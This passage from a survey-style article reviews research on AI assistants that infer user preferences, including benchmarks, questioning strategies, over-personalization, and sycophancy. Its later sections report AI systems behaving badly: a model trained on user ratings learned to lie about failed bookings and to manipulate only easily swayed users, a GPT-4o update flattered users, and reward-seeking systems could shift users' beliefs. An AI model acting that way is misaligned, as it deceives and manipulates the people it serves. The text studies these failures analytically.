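| The whole record and a written profile of the person | 50.7% | 58.9% |
| All of this and the digest of the survey answers | 61.7% | 73.2% |

Random guessing would score 25%. Models given only the question scored higher, probably because some answers are more common than others. On average, the first two weeks of the record accounted for most of the remaining gain, and the later weeks added less than two points.

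The 73.2% does not measure inference from behaviour, because the digest is a deliberately vague summary of the very answers the model has to predict. The 55.0% is closer to what an assistant with a long record could achieve, but the synthetic events raise that figure too. Zhang and colleagues reran four models on the real events alone:

| Model | Only the question | Real events | Real and synthetic events |
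|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.7% | 38.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 36.0% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.2% | 30.8% | 32.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro gained 14.4 points from the full record, but 11 of them disappeared without the synthetic events. What people actually logged raised the scores of the three stronger models by three to five points and did not help the weakest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the synthetic events make the evidence denser but do not create it, but these results suggest a less favourable reading. They did not report this test for GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear how much of its 55.0% depends on synthetic events.

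Zhang and colleagues found that the record of a user's behaviour raised accuracy by about 12 points on average, and that adding the user's written profile raised it by only 3.5 more. They infer that behaviour is much more informative than what people write about themselves. But they did not test the profile alone. They added it after the model had the record, which may already have contained much of the same information. In the runs with only real events, the record raised accuracy about as much as the profile did.

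They also report that leisure is the main source of preferences that carry over to other parts of life. Removing entertainment events lowered the scores of three GPT-5 models by 12.8 points on average, the largest drop for any domain. However, that figure covers only questions about leisure, so it supports only the weaker finding that entertainment logs help to predict tastes in entertainment.

Nobody could score 100% on this test unless people's answers were perfectly stable. The researchers treat each person's answers as correct by definition and do not report how often people would repeat them.

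### Other tests of inference from history

Four other tests measure related skills:

- Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, use public records from Polymarket, where people bet on future events.
- Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*, have models fill in what the user left out of requests such as "Book a flight for my trip".
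- Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPTARENA*, test agents that operate a shop, a discussion forum and a map on the web.
- Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, test agents that operate a phone and can ask the user questions.

The scores below are not comparable between tests, because the tasks differ. A dash means that there is no matching figure.

| Test | Whose history | Task | Without history | Best score with history |
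|---|---|---|---|---|
| JARVIS-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues | 42 real people, about half the events synthetic | Pick one of four survey answers | 35.0% | 55.0% |
| BehaviorBench, by Yang and colleagues | 2,000 real trading accounts | Predict which side of a bet the account ends up on | 53.1% | 73.2% |
| The same | The same | Predict whether the next trade is a purchase or a sale | 52.9% | 75.4% |
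| Tool calling, by Yoon and colleagues | Users assembled from existing dialogues | Fill in missing details | – | 39.9 to 82.3 out of 100, depending on the evidence |
| AdaptArena, by Shin and colleagues | Ten invented users | Complete a task on the web | 7.7% | 15.6% |
| iPrefBench, by Ning and colleagues | One invented user | Complete a task on a phone, asking if necessary | – | 47.7% |

Only JARVIS-Bench and BehaviorBench use the behaviour of real people, and some BehaviorBench accounts may be shared or automated. An account's trades depend on what the owner believes will happen as well as on what the owner likes. An account can also sell only what it holds, so a model could predict some sales just by tracking the holdings.

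BehaviorBench gives useful evidence about how to store a user's history. GPT-5.4, which scored best on both tasks, predicted final positions better from a written summary of the account's past behaviour (73.2%) than from the recent record (70.8%). It predicted single trades better from the recent record (75.4%) than from the summary (69.1%). An assistant may therefore need a summary for someone's settled habits and the raw record for what they are likely to do next.

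### From single choices to a general preference

Yoon and colleagues study a kind of inference they call *transfer*. For example, a user who has booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car asks for a flight. The agent should choose economy class, although no earlier session involved flights. Transfer is harder than *recall*, where the missing detail appears in the history several times, and *induction*, where it appears exactly once.

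Their method, PREFINE, keeps a short written description of the user's preferences. After each session:

1. A language model proposes a description, such as "prefers affordable options".
2. A verifier, also a language model, compares it with the whole history. It checks whether the evidence supports the description, whether it is general enough to reuse, whether an agent could act on it and whether it still holds over time.
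3. If the verifier rejects the description, it explains why, and the first model tries again, up to five times.

The table shows F1 scores averaged over five language models when the request itself contained no clues. F1 is high only if the agent fills in most of the missing details and most of what it fills in is right.

| Method | Recall | Induction | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history shown to the model | 49.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 |
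| A-MEM, which stores linked notes | 64.0 | 55.6 | 13.4 |
| PREFINE | 77.6 | 71.7 | 32.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the verifier. In a comparison using three of the models, repeatedly revising the description without a verifier scored 13.4, while showing the models the whole history scored 29.7. Adding the verifier to the revision process raised its score to 57.9. A model that generalises from one session can easily invent a preference, and checking that preference against the other sessions catches many of these mistakes.

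Transfer remained difficult even for PREFINE. These users are also probably more consistent than real people, because the researchers assembled each history so that choices supporting the preference outnumbered those against it. Someone who eats cheaply to afford business class would break the pattern. Every method did worse when a history contained opposing choices.

### Knowing a preference and acting on it

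AdaptArena also tests whether an agent can use what it infers. For example, a user asks how long a journey takes, and the agent can learn only from the history that this user cycles. A language model generated 120 browsing recordings, twelve for each of ten invented users, with one recording per preference. The agent searches for the two recordings most relevant to a task, has a second model infer the preference from them, and then carries out the task.

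With Gemini 3 Pro, the agent completed 15.6% of the 480 tasks. It completed 68.3% when given the user's full list of preferences and 82.9% when given only the relevant preference. The search found the right recording 71.9% of the time, so most of the failures came later. The agent's behaviour matched the right preference in only 27.7% of tasks, and it completed just under half of those. It completed 22.9% of the tasks that depended on one preference and 8.3% of those that depended on two.

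The recordings do contain evidence of the users' preferences. Two people who were not otherwise involved in the project watched 60 recordings and identified the preference in 85.8% of cases on average. Their task was easier than the agent's because they did not have to find the right recording or complete a task. When Shin and colleagues gave the agent recordings from a user with opposing preferences, its success rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as with no history. The small gain from the correct user's history therefore came from information about that user.

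AdaptArena and BehaviorBench tested models that are now several releases old. On JARVIS-Bench, GPT-6 Astra scored about six points higher than GPT-5.4 when given the same record, so newer models would probably do somewhat better on AdaptArena and BehaviorBench too.

### Details that only the user can supply

A better memory cannot supply information that was never in the history. Ning and colleagues therefore divide the missing details of each task into *inferable* details, which follow from past behaviour, and *ask-only* details, which do not. If someone says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", an assistant can identify the restaurant from their past reservations, but it has to ask for the time and the number of guests.

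iPrefBench contains 130 such tasks for an invented user called Jordan Avery, whose phone holds 3,051 past events in 26 apps. A language model plays Jordan and answers only what the agent asks. Claude Opus 5, the best of seven agents, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but completed only 47.7% of the tasks with every detail right. It got 76.3% of the inferable details right and 51.3% of the ask-only ones.

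The agents rarely asked the user about missing details. Tasks had an average of 0.89 details that an agent could learn only by asking, but Claude Opus 5 sent only 0.35 messages per task and asked about 44% of those details. Sometimes an agent noticed that a detail was missing and guessed anyway. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking in its reasoning, then decided against it. In other cases the agent did not notice that it had a choice to make. For example, one agent booking a round trip left the app's pre-filled dates unchanged.

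Giving an agent more history did not solve this. For Qwen3.8-27B, the 50 most relevant past events raised accuracy on inferable details from 35% to 63%, and the full history added nothing further. With history, the model asked fewer unnecessary questions, but it also asked about fewer of the details it could learn only by asking, 21.2% with the full history compared with 33.6% with none.

Ning and colleagues then told two agents to look for gaps and ask about them before starting:

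| Agent | When it could ask | Tasks completed | Ask-only details it asked about | Share of its requests that were necessary | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | During the task | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Also before starting | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% | 1.37 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | During the task | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Also before starting | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% | 0.84 |

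Both agents completed more tasks, but more than half of Claude Sonnet 5's requests were now unnecessary. Whether the additional completed tasks justify the unnecessary questions depends on how much Jordan minds being asked, which the test does not measure. The test may also make guessing look worse than it is, because for details the agent could learn only by asking, the designers chose answers that differed from the app's default where possible. In ordinary use, the default is often right. The test also counts any request about a detail the agent could have inferred as unnecessary, even if the agent is only confirming an expensive purchase.

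Another part of JARVIS-Bench tests whether models can predict when a person wants help. Ten models were tested on 254 moments from 15 people's logs, and the person had wanted help in 111 of the moments. The best F1 score from text was 70.5%. Always offering help would score 60.8%, and four of the ten models did no better than that.

### How much a question can tell the machine

The usual way to choose a question is by *expected information gain*, which is how much the machine expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the person's weights, θ. Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits:

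H(θ) = −Σ P(θ) log₂ P(θ)

A belief split evenly between two possibilities has an entropy of one bit, and certainty has an entropy of zero. The expected gain from a question is

gain = H(θ) − Σ P(answer) · H(θ | answer), summing over the possible answers

The machine uses its model of the person, such as the Boltzmann-rational model, to get the probability of each answer. It calculates the gain for every question it could ask and picks the question with the largest gain.

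Suppose the coffee arm assigns a 50% probability to its owner wanting the mug low rather than high, and a 90% probability to the owner wanting it upright rather than tilted. It can show the owner two paths that differ only in height, or two that differ only in tilt. Assume the owner picks the path they prefer 90% of the time.

| Question | Belief before | Belief after | Entropy before | Expected entropy after | Gain |
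|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or high? | Low: 0.50 | 0.90 or 0.10, equally likely | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Upright or tilted? | Upright: 0.90 | 0.99 (82% chance) or 0.50 (18% chance) | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The arm should ask about height. It would learn nothing by showing the owner two paths that are alike in both respects. The owner would choose at random, so the arm could not predict the answer, but neither answer would change its estimate of the owner's preferences.

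### When a question is worth its cost

Jeon and colleagues note that designers can easily add a penalty for the person's time to this rule, but they do not say when the machine should stop asking. One could decide by comparing that penalty with the expected improvement in the machine's behaviour.

Suppose that carrying the mug at the wrong height, or at the wrong tilt, causes the owner a loss of 1. Without asking, the arm has an even chance of choosing the wrong height, so the expected loss is 0.5. After asking, it chooses the wrong height 10% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.1. The arm should therefore ask if the question itself causes the owner a loss of less than 0.4.

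The question about tilt has no value by this measure, despite its gain of 0.21 bits. Without asking, the arm would hold the mug upright, with an expected loss of 0.1. Neither answer would give it a reason to change, because even a "tilted" answer only lowers the belief to 0.50. The expected loss therefore stays at 0.1. Two "tilted" answers in a row would lower the belief to 0.10 and change the arm's behaviour, provided the owner's mistakes are independent. A machine that evaluates questions one at a time can thus undervalue a series of them.

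The value of an answer also depends on how long it stays useful. If a robot arm carries coffee every morning, one answer about how high to carry the cup improves hundreds of trips. The number of guests for tomorrow's dinner matters only once, but the agent cannot book properly without it.

### Choosing the kind of question

A machine can use the same rule to decide what kind of feedback to request. For each kind, it averages the expected gain over the choices the person might make. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, this rule led the machine to request demonstrations first and comparisons later. Two earlier research groups had used the same order, but had fixed it by hand.

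Demonstrations are more useful early and comparisons later, partly because they offer different numbers of options. A comparison has two possible answers, so it supplies at most one bit. A demonstration chosen from a hundred distinct paths could supply up to 6.6 bits. Once only a few weights are uncertain, most of a demonstration is redundant, while a comparison can test exactly the feature in doubt. A demonstration also takes more effort, so accounting for effort would favour switching to comparisons sooner.

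### Questions about what the teaching missed

Careless demonstrations, like careless pushes, can make a robot overconfident, so it does not ask. Someone who demonstrates how to carry coffee past a laptop may pay no attention to how close the arm comes to their body. If the arm happens to pass close each time, the robot may become 95% sure that they like it there. If answers are 90% reliable, as before, a question about this distance then has an expected information gain of only 0.12 bits, compared with 0.53 bits if the robot considered both possibilities equally likely.

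In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) correct the robot's beliefs before it starts asking. An earlier method detects from the demonstrations which features the person neglected, and a language model identifies features irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then chooses pairs of paths by information gain and asks the person to compare them. Most of its questions are about the neglected features because most of its remaining uncertainty is about them.

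The robot can also tell the person what it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on that. To interpret the answer, it gives each feature its own rationality parameter:

P(path A chosen) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢΦᵢ(A)), summing over the features i

If the person attends only to distance from their body, β is zero for every other feature, so the answer has no effect on the likelihood of the weights on those features.

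In simulations with two kitchen-like scenes, correcting the beliefs improved the robot's behaviour over the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, in one setting after four questions. When the method wrongly labelled a well-taught feature as neglected, it threw away good information and did worse at first.

Directing the simulated person's attention helped early on, but when only one feature had been neglected, the robot's behaviour got worse after the first few questions. The robot kept learning about that feature from the answers but learned nothing about how to balance it against the others.

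Twelve people then answered questions about a simulated arm carrying coffee. Correcting the beliefs and directing attention each significantly improved what the robot learned after ten questions, and they worked better together. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features and told participants what the robot should take into account. The study therefore tested the questions, but not whether the robot can identify on its own what the teaching missed.

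Merker and colleagues also compared the effort of answering questions with that of 12 other people who had corrected a robot by giving new demonstrations. Answering questions was far less physically demanding, scoring 3.8 against 31.7 on a standard workload questionnaire. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, was not statistically significant. The questions were easier to answer when the robot named a feature to look at, but participants did not significantly prefer this. One said they liked balancing the features themselves, and another was unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

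## Harms from wrong and excessive inference about users

An assistant that rarely asks questions has to act on guesses about its user. A wrong guess can do harm, and so can a correct one used in the wrong context. Suppose an assistant has stored that its user is vegetarian and distrusts doctors. Knowing the diet helps when the user wants a recipe, but it is irrelevant to a question about a tax form. The distrust is more dangerous, because an assistant trying to respect it may soften a medical warning the user needs.

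### Personal details where they do not belong

*Over-personalization* means using what an assistant knows or guesses about a user where it does not belong. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, built 1,700 test questions from the long conversation histories of 20 users. The questions test for three failures:

- Irrelevance: the assistant brings up personal details that the question does not call for. Some questions have nothing to do with the user's interests, and others only look as if they do.
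- Sycophancy: the assistant agrees with a false fact, takes the user's side in a moral dilemma regardless of the circumstances, or confirms a memory it never stored.
- Repetition: the assistant gives nearly the same answer to different questions because it keeps using the same details.

The table shows scores out of 100 for GPT-4o-mini, where higher is better. Simple retrieval looks up similar passages from past conversations, and MemU is a more elaborate memory system.

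| Memory | Unrelated questions | Questions that only look related | Variety of answers | Resisting false facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Simple retrieval | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 38.6 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 | 37.8 |

Adding memory lowered the average score by 26.2% to 61.1% across all the models and memory systems. The first two columns make memory look worse than it is, because an assistant with no memory has no personal details to bring up. The last column is more informative, since an assistant without memory can also agree with a false claim. More elaborate memory systems usually did worse than simple retrieval, but with two Qwen3 models simple retrieval produced the most repetitive answers.

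Hu and colleagues found that the memory systems retrieved entries even when nothing stored was relevant. The models then gave more than twice as much attention to the memories as to the question, after adjusting for length.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 cases, each with a question and 4 to 16 stored memories. In 200 cases the memories came from an unrelated part of the user's life, and in another 200 they included beliefs or traits that should not affect the answer. The last 100 cases checked whether the model used helpful memories.

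| Model | Used unrelated memories | Deferred to the user's beliefs or traits | Failed to use helpful memories fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |

The first two columns do not measure how often these failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail and counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers was bad. If the three answers failed independently and all cases were equally hard, a failure rate of 22% per answer would produce the median of 53%. The memories did cause most of the leakage, though. When the researchers swapped memories at random between cases, leakage fell to between a half and a twelfth of its original rate.

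### Choosing which memories apply

The obvious remedy is to show the model only the memories relevant to the question. Pulipaka and colleagues tried two filters. One kept only memories close enough in meaning to the question, and the other used a separate language model to select them.

| Filter | Used unrelated memories | Deferred to the user | Failed to use helpful memories fully |
|---|---|---|---|
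| Similarity, no minimum | 50% | 88% | 20% |
| Similarity, at least 60% | 0% | 14% | 97% |
| Language model, before | 50% | – | 19% |
| Language model, after | 31% | Almost unchanged | 27% |

The strict similarity filter prevented the harm but also removed nearly all the benefit. Similarity is also an unreliable sign of relevance. For the OP-Bench questions that only looked related to the user, the memories that MemU retrieved had an average similarity of about 80%, so a similarity filter would let many of those memories through. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of checking or condensing memories after retrieval. The most effective raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20%, but it often reduced recall of what the user had said.

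Pulipaka and colleagues achieved a better balance with instructions to the model, which an automatic method wrote from examples of the models' failures. The instructions told the model to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat the user's opinions as facts. They reduced both kinds of failure and suppressed fewer useful memories than an instruction to ignore memory by default. However, the examples came from the same benchmark, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere.

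The trade-off is avoidable. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely missed a helpful memory and used unrelated ones much less than most models did, while GPT-4o used few unrelated memories but missed half of the helpful ones. Using helpful memories and ignoring unrelated ones seem to be separate skills, so a developer would have to train and test both.

### Why an accurate profile can encourage flattery

Because agreeing with a user is often right, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) count only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses a claim it should have corrected or qualified. To draw such agreement, they wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented users and sent them to 14 models, varying the information placed before each message.

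| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
| The user's profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| A long conversation containing personal material, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
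| A long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

The user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The increase therefore depends on the profile fitting the person making the claim, not on profile-like text in general.

This limits how much editable profiles can help. A user who can read the profile, as with CIPHER's written descriptions, can delete a false inference, such as a taste for documentaries inferred from a month of experimenting. But correcting every error produces an accurate profile, and accurate profiles caused the most flattery here. Deleting entries that should not affect answers would probably help more than correcting them, though users did not edit their own profiles in OP-Bench, PersistBench or the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

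Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that assistants should leave the profile out when a question calls for a factual correction. They did not test this, and the assistant would first have to recognise such questions. The effect was weaker after a long conversation, so the profile's position may also matter.

The same study examined three collections of human preferences and found only weak support for the common explanation that flattery arises because human raters reward it. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. For invalid moral claims, the margin was 23.4 points towards agreement in one collection and 2.3 points against it in another.

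Automated judges are another possible source of inappropriate agreement. The researchers had a language model write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Under the social harmony rule, the judge was to reward answers that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user has the facts wrong. They trained a small model on each of 20 such rules, and on a matching rule that rewarded the opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rules and 36.9% with the opposite ones. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and with 20 values chosen at random, the difference went in both directions.

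### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The withdrawal is therefore stronger evidence about training on user approval than about stored profiles.

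Pre-release tests also relied on approval. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update. It later promised to add one and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

### Gaining approval by changing the user

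Flattery works on a user whose wishes stay the same. A system that seeks approval can also gain by changing those wishes. The methods described so far treat the weights θ as fixed, but Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let θ change over time and depend on what the system does. Here θ covers anything that affects how a person judges the system, including beliefs and emotions. A system that collects approval as it goes maximises

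Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}; θ_t), summing over the time steps t

so each step counts according to who the person is at that moment. In the paper's example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and the first one a system shows him scores −100. It also turns him into a believer, who gives each later one a score of +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the totals are:

| Steps | Total from showing conspiracy theories | Total from doing nothing |
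|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 800 | 0 |

From the third step on, converting Bob earns the system more reward, although he would have objected beforehand. Training can therefore produce this behaviour without the system intending it.

Using a different version of the person as the judge does not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, five of which are:

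| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections to the influence count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The system holds the person to wishes they might have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system has no reason to help them improve on that, and may still influence them |
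| Every possible version of the person, each of whom must find the result at least as good as no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

They find that all eight objectives either allow unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. In Bob's case, the last one rules out showing him the theories, because the original Bob objects. It would also rule out many useful kinds of teaching or therapy if some version of the person objected to them.

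After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the sycophancy to giving short-term feedback too much weight and promised to give long-term satisfaction more. According to Carroll and colleagues' analysis, this change can help or hurt. Optimizing for long-term satisfaction can discourage clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. It can also reward a system for slowly influencing the user, as with Bob, who is entirely satisfied in the long run.

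### Exploiting the users easiest to sway

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training a model on user approval teaches it to manipulate and deceive users. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error. It also learned to encourage users to take drugs or steal when they wanted that encouragement.

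At first all the simulated users rewarded such answers. The researchers then made only 2% of them easy to sway, and the model learned to behave harmfully with those users and normally with the rest. Some arithmetic shows why so few are enough. Suppose 98% of users approve only of honest answers and 2% only of flattering ones:

| The model's behaviour | Share of users who approve |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 98% |
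| Flattering with everyone | 2% |
| Flattering only with users who reward it | 100% |

Honesty is a model's best strategy when it cannot tell users apart, but once it can infer which users will reward flattery, it does better by flattering them. Personalization makes this a particular danger because it lets the model learn about individual users, whereas paid raters are usually anonymous to it.

The remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to change the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Williams and colleagues also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking, which is harder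 to detect.

No real users took part, and the researchers described the vulnerable users as gullible, although they report that the results held without such obvious labels. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they cannot show how often it happens in products.

### What studies of real users add

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users gave favourable ratings, at least in the short term, to real conversations with Claude that could disempower them, for instance by leaving them with false beliefs. A company that trained on such ratings could therefore reward the wrong behaviour. But users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer to the same message.

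Using an assistant can also change what people want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, whether or not they had wanted it at first. In a 28-day study with 981 people, daily conversations with AI shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. The change may be a sensible response to a good experience, and Shi and colleagues did not test whether the AI had been rewarded in training for causing it.

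Personalization may not be the main cause of such changes. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. The model could draw on earlier conversations with one group and on a summary of survey answers from a second, and it had no information about a third. People's sense of closeness to the model and their view of its competence changed mainly with repeated use, not with personalization. Personalization did affect how they sought advice and shared information. The researchers had planned for about 1,140 participants in order to detect fairly small differences, so the study may have missed some. Five days is also a short time for a relationship with an assistant.

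Evidence is also mixed on whether tailoring a message to the listener makes it more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues cite Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that tailoring political arguments had only a small effect compared with changing the model or its strategy, and Matz and colleagues, who found that tailored messages were significantly more persuasive. Language models also cannot yet predict precisely how far a conversation will shift someone's beliefs. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), their predictions for manipulative conversations had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual shifts, which accounts for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation between people.

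These findings make widespread manipulation through profiles seem less likely than the simulations might suggest, but the incentive that Carroll and colleagues described remains. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that most training and evaluation methods for language models still assume that people's preferences stay fixed. Such methods cannot count a change in the user as a harm.

### What an agent's choices reveal to outsiders

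An agent that books restaurants or negotiates for its user also shows outsiders what it has inferred. They can learn from its choices in the same way that it learned from the user's. Suppose a caterer thinks that 10% of customers are vegetarian. An agent acting for a vegetarian chooses a vegetarian menu 95% of the time, and other agents do so 30% of the time. If the choices are independent, Bayes' rule gives:

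| Vegetarian menus chosen in a row | Probability that the user is vegetarian |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.78 |

Three of the agent's choices together are strong evidence that the user is vegetarian, though no single choice reveals it. That information is harmless, but an agent's choices could reveal an illness or money trouble in the same way.

In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much an outsider could learn about a user by sending ordinary requests to the user's agent, without access to the user's account or records. Their method scored 0.619 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards complete and correct descriptions of what the agent holds about the user. The best of seven existing methods scored 0.100, since most of them look for stored text or hidden instructions. On memory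 services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, the new method averaged 0.500 with at most three requests, and the best alternative averaged 0.180. These service tests used invented users and covered only information the researchers knew had been stored, so the scores do not measure how much of a real user's history is at risk.

Hiding or summarising the records does not prevent this, because the agent's choices still reveal the information. Li and colleagues tested three defences. Two examined each response before the agent released it. The third compared each choice with the one the agent would have made without personalisation, and withheld some of the choices that differed.

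| Defence | Average recovery score |
|---|---|
| Check whether the response is appropriate to disclose | 0.32 |
| Consider how the other party could use the response | 0.44 |
| Compare with the choice made without personalization | 0.19 |

The comparison protected users best, but it also gave the worst task performance of the three defences on two of the four benchmarks. Some loss of performance is hard to avoid, because a choice that suits the user reveals something about them. An agent could limit what it reveals by using a sensitive memory only when the user would lose more from a generic choice than from disclosure. Allowing users to delete such memories would also help, but only if the system also deletes the inferences it drew from them.

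### When inferred wishes conflict with a designer's limits

Many of these remedies depend on limits that a designer sets, and people disagree about how far a user's wishes should change those limits. OpenAI argued in its first statement on the withdrawal that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. It wanted users to be able to change the model's behaviour "to the extent that it is safe and feasible", which leaves the company to decide what is safe.

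There is a good case for giving users more say, because a designer's limits are also guesses about what people want. Mehta and colleagues warned that a robot that relies too heavily on its designer's expectations cannot learn from an owner with unusual tastes. Carroll and colleagues add that a designer who picks one version of a person's wishes as the correct one makes a moral choice on that person's behalf.

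A user's preference may be a product of the system that is meant to learn it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues for learning from individuals, but concedes that a system could gradually shift a user's preferences towards its own ends while appearing to serve them. Williams and colleagues warn that a user could also train an assistant, even by accident, to behave harmfully only with that user. General tests would probably miss this, because the behaviour appears only with that user's profile.

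Even wishes that the user states outright can conflict. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. The assistant must choose between respecting her plan and respecting her freedom to change her mind, and more accurate inference would not settle that choice. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort in the fact that people help each other acceptably without a theory that answers such questions.

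Designers can decide which inferred preferences an assistant should act on by considering how much harm a mistake would do. A user whose assistant wrongly infers a liking for short emails can add a sentence, but one whose assistant wrongly leaves out medical warnings may never learn what was omitted. An assistant can therefore safely rely on inference for matters such as length and tone, but a designer has good reason to require an explicit request before the assistant relaxes a protective limit, and to keep some limits in place whatever the user asks.
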